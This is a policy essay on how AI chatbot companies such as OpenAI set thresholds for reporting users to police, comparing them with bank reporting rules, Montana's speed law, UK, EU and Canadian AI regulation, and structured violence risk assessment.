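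In November 2026, Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, testified to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a teenager murdered three girls in 2024. He gave a different account of who decides, saying that experts in the legal team make the judgment calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. He repeated that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, and said that the referral process had improved since the attack. If investigators tend to favour reporting and lawyers tend to favour privacy, moving the final decision from one group to the other would change the threshold in practice, even if its wording stayed the same.

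### Deliberate changes and possible drift

OpenAI deliberately made its criteria more flexible, brought in outside experts and stopped requiring a stated target, means and timing, so these changes were not drift. But it kept the phrase "imminent and credible risk", which made the change hard to see from outside. Without O'Leary's letter, a user comparing the company's February and April statements could easily have concluded that nothing important had changed.

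The restrictions OpenAI announced on 30 October were deliberate too. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, and it will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account. These new thresholds trigger milder actions than a referral, but they also rely on vague terms. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company does not define the "warning signs" that will make ChatGPT more cautious.

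No public evidence shows that OpenAI's referral threshold has drifted. The argument over ten cases is evidence of vagueness, because different people read the same standard differently at about the same time. The rise in referrals is measured from a reported figure that predates the new criteria, so we can't use it to separate the effect of those criteria from any further shift in how reviewers apply them.

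Reviewers' standards could still plausibly drift. OpenAI's reviewers have had very painful feedback about a missed case, and their criteria now give them more discretion, so they might refer a conversation to the police in September that they would have closed in March. OpenAI could check for drift by mixing a reference set of old cases into the reviewers' work every few months.

### Who should decide what the police hear

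The employees who wanted more referrals can appeal to the expected-cost rule, which supports a low cut-off when missing a threat could lead to a mass shooting. Requiring credible and imminent planning means requiring much stronger evidence. But we don't know how much harm a referral would have prevented in this case. Police had already visited the shooter's home, and a tip about her conversations might have led them to check again for guns or might have changed nothing.

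Robert Diab emphasizes this history. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* summarizes his view that the tragedy may reveal more about failures in mental-health and crisis services than about AI regulation. He argues that chatbot companies see huge amounts of fictional, emotional and hypothetical violence, and lack the personal context to tell which threats are credible. A legal duty to report could make them report far too much, overwhelm the police and discourage people from confiding in chatbots. He would prefer that companies, governments, police and mental-health experts work together voluntarily on better protocols.

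The law professor Michael Geist also opposes lower reporting thresholds, but he wants the government to require transparency. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he warns that the argument for lower thresholds would extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. He would make companies disclose their standards for escalating cases and publish how many they report to the police each year. If the public then found the standards too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He thinks people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether it followed it, even though reporting the account would have been better in hindsight.

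Under Geist's proposal, the public would have seen a stricter standard before the shooting and could have argued about it then. But annual totals alone would be as hard to interpret as the figure of 200. Companies would also need to publish how many accounts reached each stage and what happened after the referrals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any of these numbers.

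Others want companies to have a legal duty to report. In the United States, federal law lets a company disclose conversations in an emergency but doesn't require it to. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes a system modelled on the one for child sexual abuse material, which companies must report to a national tipline once they know about it. When a company's algorithms flagged content as a serious threat, the company would send it to a similar tipline, and independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. Canadian lawmakers have taken up related questions in Bill C-34.

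This would take the hardest decisions away from a company that has its own reputation to protect, and experts who saw cases from many companies could decide them more consistently. But the comparison with child abuse images is imperfect, because companies can match many of those images against a database and can't identify serious threats that way. Even for abuse material, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the tipline in the first half of 2026. Large fines for failing to report threats would give companies good reason to lower their cut-offs and send the experts far more harmless conversations than the experts could read. Van Dort accepts that a duty to report might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was not clearly imminent.

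American courts may create a duty before legislators do. British Columbia sued OpenAI in a California court on 21 September 2026. It was the 38th case filed in that court over the shooting, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California decision about a psychotherapist's duty when a patient threatens someone. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. OpenAI hasn't yet responded to the substance of the claims, and argues that they should be heard in British Columbia.

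The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, and then did so carelessly. If that argument succeeds, a company that publishes an exact threshold will give future plaintiffs a precise standard to hold it to, while one that promises only to act "when appropriate" may be safer in court. Lawmakers who want clear thresholds would then need to require them, or protect companies that publish and follow them.

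### Self-harm scores in Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, raises the question of what a company should do when its systems give a user's messages high scores for self-harm. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems gave his messages such scores and that no action followed. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*.

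If the parents are right about the scores, the classifier worked. The fault would lie in the rest of the threshold, which should specify who sees a high score and what they do about it.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy" (TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*). A self-harm case therefore could not lead to a referral, however high its score, although a threat to someone else could. One argument for this policy is that armed officers can make a suicidal crisis worse. But a company can also act without involving the police, by alerting a parent, asking a reviewer to read the conversation or having the chatbot stop discussing methods.

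By October 2025, OpenAI had added one of these options. It told parents that they "may be notified" if its systems and reviewers detected "possible signs of serious self harm" in a teenager's conversations. A year later, the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when conversations turned to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders (CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*). OpenAI's promise sets no deadline, so even a very late alert would be consistent with it.

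Acting on every high score would be impractical, since some of the messages will come from novelists, nurses or worried friends. Repeated high scores from one teenager over several weeks are much stronger evidence than a single one. If the classifier scores each message separately, the company has to add up the scores by account to detect the repetition. It then has to decide how many high scores, within what period, will send the account to a reviewer, and how many hours the reviewer has to respond.

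## The record of laws: suspicion, round numbers and rules for AI

Lawmakers who want chatbot companies to report dangerous users can look at American banks, which have reported customers to the government for more than fifty years. The banks apply both an exact number and an open standard, often to the same customer.

### Cash above $10,000 and anything suspicious

A US bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. It must also file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime or the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Both reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which lets police and other agencies search them.

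The Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions in advance, so an inspector can prove a breach by comparing the bank's records with its filings. Bank staff have to judge what counts as suspicious activity one customer at a time. A regulator who wants to punish a missed report of suspicious activity has to argue that the bank had reason to suspect something, usually after the crime has come to light.

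FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the recent totals:

| Fiscal year | Suspicious activity reports | Currency transaction reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

Reports of suspicious activity rose by about 12% over these three years and cash reports by about 4%. Like a flag rate, the number of suspicious activity reports could have risen because crime increased, detection improved or banks became quicker to suspect people.

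Inflation partly explains the longer rise in cash reports. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calculated that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Annual filings have grown by about 62% since 2002, and an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut them by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Because the threshold stayed fixed as prices rose, it covered increasingly ordinary transactions, even when everyone read the rule correctly.

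### How fines can make banks report everything

The open standard has a different weakness. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) analyses it with a model of a bank and a government. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receive a usually correct signal about whether the transaction is money laundering. It then decides whether to report. If it doesn't, the government may still discover the laundering and fine the bank, but the bank faces no fine for reporting an honest customer.

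Let I be the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, F the fine, and p the probability of laundering given the signal. A bank that has monitored the transaction reports it when the expected fine is greater than the cost of a report, c:

I × F × p > c

In an invented example, 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a suspicious signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with an unsuspicious signal has a chance of about 0.11%. A report costs the bank $100, monitoring a transaction costs it $10, and the government would uncover one in ten unreported cases.

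| Fine for a missed case | Reports per 100,000 transactions | Laundering among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $23,000 | 0 | 0 | None |
| About $23,000 to $892,000 | 10,800 | 900 | 8.3% |
| Above about $892,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

A small fine costs the bank less than monitoring would, so the bank does nothing. A moderate fine makes it monitor transactions and report the ones that look suspicious. A large enough fine makes even unsuspicious transactions worth reporting, so the bank reports everything. The government then knows no more about which transactions to investigate than if the bank had reported nothing.

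Takáts concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder. In the example, doubling the chance of discovery would halve the highest safe fine to about $446,000. A government that responds to a terrorist attack by raising both fines and investigative effort can therefore end up with worse information. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. A fee of $100 would double the cost of reporting and raise the highest safe fine to about $1.8 million.

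The model assumes the bank can't convey how suspicious it is, only whether it is reporting. That is too pessimistic for a chatbot company, which could send the police the relevant messages and an estimate of the danger so that officers could deal with the worst cases first. But if a law fined the company only for threats it failed to report, it would have the same reason as the banks to report too much.

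US figures from the period fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports regardless of whether the conduct was suspicious.

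This evidence is weaker than the model. Takáts had to assume, from rough estimates of the underground economy, that the amount of laundering stayed about the same. Prosecutors may also have brought fewer laundering cases after September 2001 because they were busy with terrorism, regardless of the quality of the banks' reports.

A later study in Italy, with better data, found a more encouraging result. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not, before and after the inspections. The inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, mainly where the authorities had followed up with some action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. High-quality reports increased as well as low-quality ones.

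These results are consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts better reporting when pressure rises from a low level. They show that penalties don't necessarily flood the authorities with useless reports. But the size of the penalty matters, and American penalties have since become very large. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank.

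### What 26 million reports produce

Investigators do use the reports. FinCEN counted almost 64 million searches of its data in the 2025 fiscal year. In a survey of about 1,400 people who search the data, 91% found the information valuable, although FinCEN warns that the response rate was low. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, found at least one report linked to the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened that year.

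That last figure can overstate the reports' value. A restaurant owner who evades tax may have a dozen cash reports on file simply because restaurants take cash, and investigators might have caught the owner without them. A better measure is the share of new investigations that begin with a report. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7% of new investigations originated from one of the reports that financial institutions and businesses file. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency transaction report.

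So about 10% of the investigations began with one of the 4.8 million suspicion reports, and about 1% with one of the 21.5 million cash reports. A report filed under the open standard of suspicion was roughly 43 times as likely to start an investigation as a cash report. The comparison is approximate because some investigations will have begun with reports from earlier years. Bank staff who judge each case evidently filter out many harmless customers whom a fixed cash threshold catches.

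Most reports of either kind still have no visible result. About 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4%, concerned people under investigation in the five FBI programmes for which FinCEN gives figures. Other agencies will have used other reports, and some reports become useful years later. GAO found that law enforcement accessed only a small percentage of cash reports. None of these figures measures precision, because they don't include how many reported customers had committed a crime.

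### Deposits just below the line

Criminals learned to split a large sum into several deposits below $10,000, which is called "smurfing" or structuring. According to Takáts, this way around the threshold led to the suspicious activity report in 1996. A bank that sees a customer deposit $9,500 four days in a row can report that as suspicious, even though each deposit is below the threshold. The authorities left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn what to avoid.

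Congress also made it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report. Applying the reporting rule had taken only arithmetic, but this crime depends on intent. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew that splitting deposits was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement later that year. Prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to avoid the report, which can be difficult because a shopkeeper may have an innocent reason to deposit $9,000 at a time, such as an insurance policy that covers only $10,000 in cash.

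The exact line thus needs an open standard behind it. Banks used the line to make the standard feel safer to apply, and many treated any deposit close to $10,000 as suspicious. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance that a transaction near the line doesn't by itself require a report. They also confirmed that banks need not record why they decided against filing one. Skipping that record saves work, but it makes the standard harder to check, since nobody can later compare the customers a bank reported with those it considered but didn't report.

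An exact number can also change abruptly. In April 2025, FinCEN began requiring money-transfer and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200 instead of $10,000. When it renewed the order in September, it raised the figure to $1,000. Anyone could see and dispute both changes, which would not be possible if a bank quietly changed what it considers suspicious.

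The national threshold for cash reports has not changed, although a Senate bill from October 2025 would raise it to $30,000. GAO reports a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling the dollar thresholds for both cash reports and suspicious activity reports would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose useful intelligence. In about 70% of IRS investigations based solely on a cash report, a suspect had reports on combined transactions below $20,000. Only about 1% of IRS investigations start from a cash report, so a $20,000 threshold would have put at most about 0.8% of new investigations at risk, though it would also have removed some background information from many others.

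### Montana's speed limit without a number

Montana is a rare example of a state replacing an open standard with a number for the same conduct. When the national speed limit ended in December 1995, Montana returned to its old daytime rule for cars, commonly called "reasonable and prudent". The statute required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper" in the conditions, and listed factors such as traffic, brakes and the width of the road.

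In March 1996, a highway patrol officer stopped Rudy Stanko, who was driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 miles per hour on a dry two-lane highway. The officer thought 85 was too fast for the hills and curves but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the rule as a speed limit by four votes to three. The majority held that an ordinary driver could not know what speed was legal, and that the law left police officers, judges and juries to decide how fast was too fast. In a companion case, the court upheld Stanko's convictions for reckless driving. Reckless driving is also an open standard, but it requires disregard for people's safety.

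The legislature adopted a daytime limit of 75 miles per hour on interstate highways in 1999. Before that, the officer at the roadside decided what speed was lawful after the driver had already chosen one. With the new limit, drivers could know the lawful speed in advance, and a radar reading was enough to prove a breach. The limit could still be badly suited to the conditions, since 75 is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty desert road in June.

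Montana's crash figures can't settle the argument over speed limits, though people have used them on both sides. Federal crash data show about 200 road deaths in the state in 1996, 265 in 1997, 237 in 1998, 220 in 1999 and 237 in 2000. The largest change, a rise of 65 deaths, came while the daytime law stayed the same. Chance alone would often move a yearly total of this size by 15 or more. The totals also include deaths at night and on slower roads, where the open standard never applied.

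Some drivers' groups point to the low number of deaths in the months after the ruling, when Montana had no daytime limit it could enforce. But the state had only about 20 road deaths a month, so a few months with fewer deaths are weak evidence. A fairer test would compare daytime deaths per mile driven on the affected highways with the rate in a neighbouring state that had a numerical limit throughout. Even that test would show only whether the limit saved lives, not whether officers applied the law consistently, and a state could have safe roads without consistent enforcement.

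Tickets are a better place to look for inconsistent enforcement, but they record only the speeds of drivers whom officers stopped and charged, not those of drivers whom officers saw and let go. If one officer wrote tickets at 80 and another only at 95, the second might have been more lenient or might have patrolled a straighter road. To find out which, someone would have had to show several officers the same cars in the same conditions, much as the lawyers who reviewed police stops judged the same written accounts.

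### Four ways to fill in a threshold for AI

Legislators writing rules for AI and online content have spread the work of defining a threshold in different ways.

| Law or code | Threshold | Who supplies the content, and when | How someone would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | "Reasonable grounds to infer" that content is illegal | The regulator in general guidance, then the company in each case | The regulator shows that the company's systems were inadequate |
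| EU code of practice | Measurable levels of risk | The developer, before it releases a model | The European Commission shows that the developer failed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 calculations in training | Legislators in 2024, with later changes by the Commission | Training records |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | The company's own criteria for telling the police, "if any" | The company, perhaps with later guidance from a regulator | The company's disclosure is missing or false |

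Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) requires online services to identify and deal with illegal content long before any court rules on it. A service has to use all the relevant information reasonably available to it. It should treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the writer's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. If someone sends a threat to a former partner, the service has to consider whether the sender meant to cause fear and whether the rest of the conversation suggests a joke.

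This is a more useful instruction than "remove threatening posts", because it splits the judgment into questions that two reviewers can answer separately. It still doesn't specify how probable the inference must be. In December 2024 Ofcom, the communications regulator, published long guidance on how to judge particular offences, with examples of what points towards or away from each.

Ofcom has not turned the test into error rates for automated tools. In its code, it recommends that many services use a database of known child abuse images to detect uploaded copies, including slightly altered ones. Services should strike an "appropriate balance" between precision and recall, considering the risk of harm, the share of matches that are wrong and how well they catch the mistakes. Those are the right quantities, but without limits on them, one company might accept one wrong match in ten and another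 one in a thousand. Apple set a far more exact target, planning to keep wrongly flagged accounts below one in a trillion, although no law required it. In its guidance on checking users' ages, Ofcom similarly calls for "highly effective" methods without setting a minimum accuracy.

The Act itself contains one exception. Ofcom can order a service to use particular technology against terrorist or child abuse content, but only if the technology meets minimum accuracy standards approved by a government minister. Those standards could contain numbers. In ordinary enforcement, though, Ofcom judges a company's systems and processes rather than a single wrong verdict, and a company that adopts the measures in the code counts as complying. An investigator can check fairly easily whether the company installed the recommended tool, but would find it much harder to show that the company struck the wrong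 balance.

The European Union's code of practice for the developers of the most capable AI models leaves more to the companies. They define their own levels, or "tiers", for each serious risk, such as help with biological weapons. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain why it would consider the risk acceptable or not. The code doesn't set the levels, so two developers could choose very different ones and both comply.

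Companies' own frameworks vary in how measurable their thresholds are. OpenAI's 2025 framework put a model at its "high" level for biology if the model could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats. Testers can tell from "counterfactual" that they should compare people who have the model with people who don't, but "meaningful" doesn't specify how large the difference must be. Anthropic's 2025 policy was much more exact about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds was a roughly thousandfold increase, within a single year, in the effective computing power behind the world's most capable model. Anthropic calculated this as two years of progress at the earlier average rate.

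In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. In one trial, people who wrote plans for obtaining such a weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. The decision shows how a company can act on a threshold that it can't measure precisely. Applying the stricter safeguards by default settles what the company does in a borderline case, but outsiders still depend on the company to say when a case is borderline.

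The code is voluntary, so ignoring it is not an offence in itself. The Commission would have to show that a developer had broken the AI Act's underlying duty to assess and reduce serious risks. From August 2026, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's 2025 law goes further in one respect, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law and can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The attorney general can compare what the company did with what it promised, which is easier than proving that a risk was unacceptable.

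### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

All these duties apply only to the most advanced models, which legislators have mostly identified by the number of calculations used to train them. The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). President Biden's revoked executive order used 10^26, as does California's law.

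A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, using a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 15.6 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). That works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's. Two experts with access to the training records would reach almost the same figure, but no one could expect the same agreement about whether a model poses a "serious risk".

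The computing power used to train a model only roughly indicates what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train now could be matched two years later by one that takes 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

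The threshold also covers more models as training budgets grow. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, up from only a handful two years earlier. The threshold therefore goes out of date in two ways, by missing small models that have become capable and by covering large ones that are no longer exceptional. The $10,000 cash threshold went out of date only in the second way, by covering transactions that were no longer unusually large.

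European legislators prepared for this by making the number a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to notify the Commission but can argue that the model doesn't pose serious risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and can amend the figure as technology changes. That keeps most cases easy to decide and leaves judgment for the exceptions. It works only if the Commission revisits the number, which the US Treasury has failed to do with its cash-reporting threshold for more than half a century.

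### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), introduced on 10 June 2026, comes closest to regulating the decision OpenAI faced before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026) promised that chatbot operators would have to disclose when they report users in a crisis, whether those users are a danger to themselves or others.

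The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, is narrower than the government's announcement. Section 58 would require each regulated chatbot operator to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan must describe the "criteria and processes, if any" the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure "another individual". Despite the announcement's wording, that clause would not cover a policy on reporting users who may harm only themselves.

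The words "if any" matter most, because they would let an operator with no criteria comply by disclosing that it has none. An operator that reported only users who named a victim, a weapon and a time could comply by publishing that rule. The bill uses the phrase "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" only to define what operators must disclose. The phrase sounds like a low threshold for calling the police, though, and some companies may treat it as a hint about when to report. They would find it hard to apply, because American judges gave widely different percentages when asked about the similar phrase "reasonable suspicion", and the bill's phrase requires suspicion only of a risk.

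Section 51, by contrast, sets a threshold, though for a milder action. If a user expresses a suicidal thought, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. An inspector could test this by typing such messages. Reviewers would still disagree about whether a user has expressed an intention when the user is a novelist writing as a first-person narrator, or a man who writes that he could kill his business partner.

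The plan must also give the number of notifications to the police, name each agency and describe the circumstances. Canadians could then track a company's referrals over time, which isn't possible with the single quarterly total OpenAI has published. But the bill doesn't require companies to disclose how many accounts reviewers considered and decided not to report, or what the police found.

Only the regulator would see some of this. The public version of the plan must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about notifications that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Operators may also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. A company might argue that its detailed criteria are confidential because people could use them to avoid detection. The bill doesn't distinguish the general standard from the signals a classifier uses.

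The bill leaves much of the rest to be decided later. A law firm's bulletin on Mondaq counts more than 30 separate powers to make regulations, and the undecided details include how many users a service must have to fall under the law. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. One member of parliament defended this, claiming that a bill addressing everything would run to 1,500 pages. According to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, the Commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police, so a common threshold might come from the regulator instead of Parliament.

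The general duties are vaguer for chatbots than for social media. Both kinds of service would have to take "adequate" measures against harmful content. Section 32, which covers social media, lists factors the Commission must consider, including how well the measures work and the size of the service. It also protects users from unreasonable limits on their expression. Section 49, the equivalent for chatbots, has neither the list nor the protection.

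According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the Commission could order an operator to comply if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the operator was breaking the law. It could impose penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, and courts could impose larger fines for some offences. Operators could defend themselves by showing due diligence. A missing safety plan would be easy to prove, and a false or misleading statement would be an offence. But while California's law requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they disclose, the bill's disclosure clause doesn't require them to follow the criteria they disclose. If reviewers quietly applied a stricter standard than the published one, the Commission would have to find out and then show that the plan had been misleading.

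Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that unclear duties and large penalties will push companies to monitor more conversations and send more of them to the police. Takáts makes a similar argument about banks, but the incentive in the bill is weaker. A bank can be fined for failing to make a report, whereas the bill's disclosure clause carries no penalty for failing to notify the police of a threat. The prediction would be much more plausible if the Commission issued guidance on notifying the police and then treated a missed case as evidence that a company's measures were inadequate. Lawsuits after an attack could create the same pressure, even without the bill.

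Parliament can still change the wording. The bill must finish its committee stage and then pass the House of Commons and the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass* (2026). MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The debate has centred on the age limit of 16 for social media accounts and on the definition of hateful content. The Conservatives want the definition to cover "intense and extreme" hate instead of content that foments "vilification and detestation". Both versions are open standards, and the argument is about how severe the content must be.

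According to BetaKit's *Ottawa introduces bill to ban social media for kids under 16*, officials told reporters that the Commission could be running within 18 months of the bill becoming law. If the bill became law in March 2027, Canada might not have a working regulator to read the companies' criteria until September 2028.

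## Rewriting a vague threshold so that it can be checked

Canada's regulator may one day read every chatbot company's criteria for calling the police, but it will learn little from a phrase such as "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The phrase combines wording that OpenAI has used at different times, and staff at other companies apply similar wording. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that Anthropic's systems flagged one of the woman's entries. A human reviewer judged it a credible threat and told the police, and the woman now faces a criminal charge. The reviewer may well have been right, but an outsider can't tell from the word "credible" which facts the reviewer relied on, or whether a colleague would have reported the same entry.

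A company can make the decision to flag or block an AI output easier to check by splitting that decision into smaller ones. Psychologists who assess violent offenders have studied for decades how far to split up a decision.

### Free judgment, checklists and formulas

Assessors who use free judgment choose which facts matter and how to combine them. An actuarial tool gives points for fixed items and adds them up by a formula. Structured professional judgment lies between the two, because the assessor has to rate every item on a list of known risk factors but then decides what the ratings mean overall. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* lists the usual steps. The assessor gathers information, identifies which factors are present, considers how relevant each one is to this person, works out how the person might become violent, plans how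 to manage the risk and states a conclusion.

Structure improves predictions. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies, with 45,673 judgments, that directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. The tools' total scores predicted violence better, even after adjusting for weaknesses in the studies. Older evidence was much poorer. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) rated 89% of 46 earlier studies of unstructured judgment as having a high risk of bias. Many of those studies had not asked anyone for a prediction, and assumed that officials who released a prisoner thought the prisoner was safe.

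The 2021 review also describes two experiments relevant to content reviewers. In the first, untrained people who were told after each prediction whether it was right predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial scoring tool. In the second, people who got no such feedback did significantly worse than the tools. A company's investigators also get little feedback, so they resemble the second group.

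Formulas don't seem to predict violence better than structured judgment. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients leaving secure hospitals. It compared tools by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who later commits violence has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The most studied structured-judgment tool and a well-known formula both had a modest AUC of 0.69. Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal* also finds the two approaches about equally accurate, and reports that studies by a tool's own designers show results about twice as good as independent studies do.

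A chatbot company has a practical reason to prefer structured judgment over a formula. Building a formula requires data on what happened to thousands of earlier users, which the company doesn't have.

Structured judgment still leaves room for assessors to disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

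*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement between raters can fall sharply outside research projects. Two experienced researchers who rated 50 cases with one structured-judgment tool had a kappa of 0.93. When 33 trained practitioners used the same tool, their kappa was 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on another. The review considers anything below 0.60 unsatisfactory. On the first case, experienced practitioners reached 0.55 and the others 0.29. Eight practitioners using a fixed scale did better, at about 0.80, but they rated different cases. None of the 20 studies in the review tested whether a tool could predict extremist violence before it happened.

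A good list in a company's policy doesn't guarantee that its investigators will agree. AI judges might agree more, but they could still be wrong. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study with invented cases, found that AI models agreed with one another more than human experts did but gave consistently higher risk scores.

### An illustrative rewrite

The version below is an illustration, and experts would need to test its numbers and list before anyone used it. It covers only harm to others because a self-harm crisis needs a different response.

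| Part | Old wording | Illustrative new wording | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | "Imminent" | Within 90 days of the decision, even if the user names no date | How soon someone might act on an undated plan |
| Severity | "Serious physical harm" | Death, rape, or an injury that would normally need hospital treatment | How badly an attack would hurt someone |
| Indicators | None | A real target; access to a weapon; study of the place or of the target's movements; a date; a stated intention; a practical step outside the chat; earlier violence or threats | Whether each one is "present", "absent" or "unknown" |
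| Probability | "Credible risk" | Refer if both estimates are 10% or more; close if both are below 1%; treat anything else as doubtful | The estimates |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Two trained investigators, neither of whom sees the other's answers | How each investigator weighs the indicators |
| Doubt | No rule | A psychologist trained in threat assessment decides within 24 hours. If the psychologist is unsure, refer if a real target and access to a weapon are both "present"; otherwise look again after seven days | Whether the psychologist is sure enough |
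| Override | No rule | The head of investigations may change the result, but must give written reasons that cite a fact the list omits | Whether that fact matters enough |

The time horizon and the probability depend on each other. If a user has a 2% chance of attacking someone in any given month, the chance is about 6% over three months and 22% over a year. Under these bands, the same user would be a doubtful case with a 90-day horizon and a clear referral with a one-year horizon. A threshold therefore needs both a probability and a period. With a 90-day horizon, a user can also count as a danger without naming a date.

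The bands follow from the expected-cost rule, again assuming that a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a wrongful visit. The doubtful range is roughly where people who choose different ratios within those limits would disagree.

For each indicator marked "present", the investigators would have to quote the passage that supports it. They would read everything on the account from the past 90 days, because a danger may become visible only across several conversations. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that this is the only way to identify a credible threat, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*.

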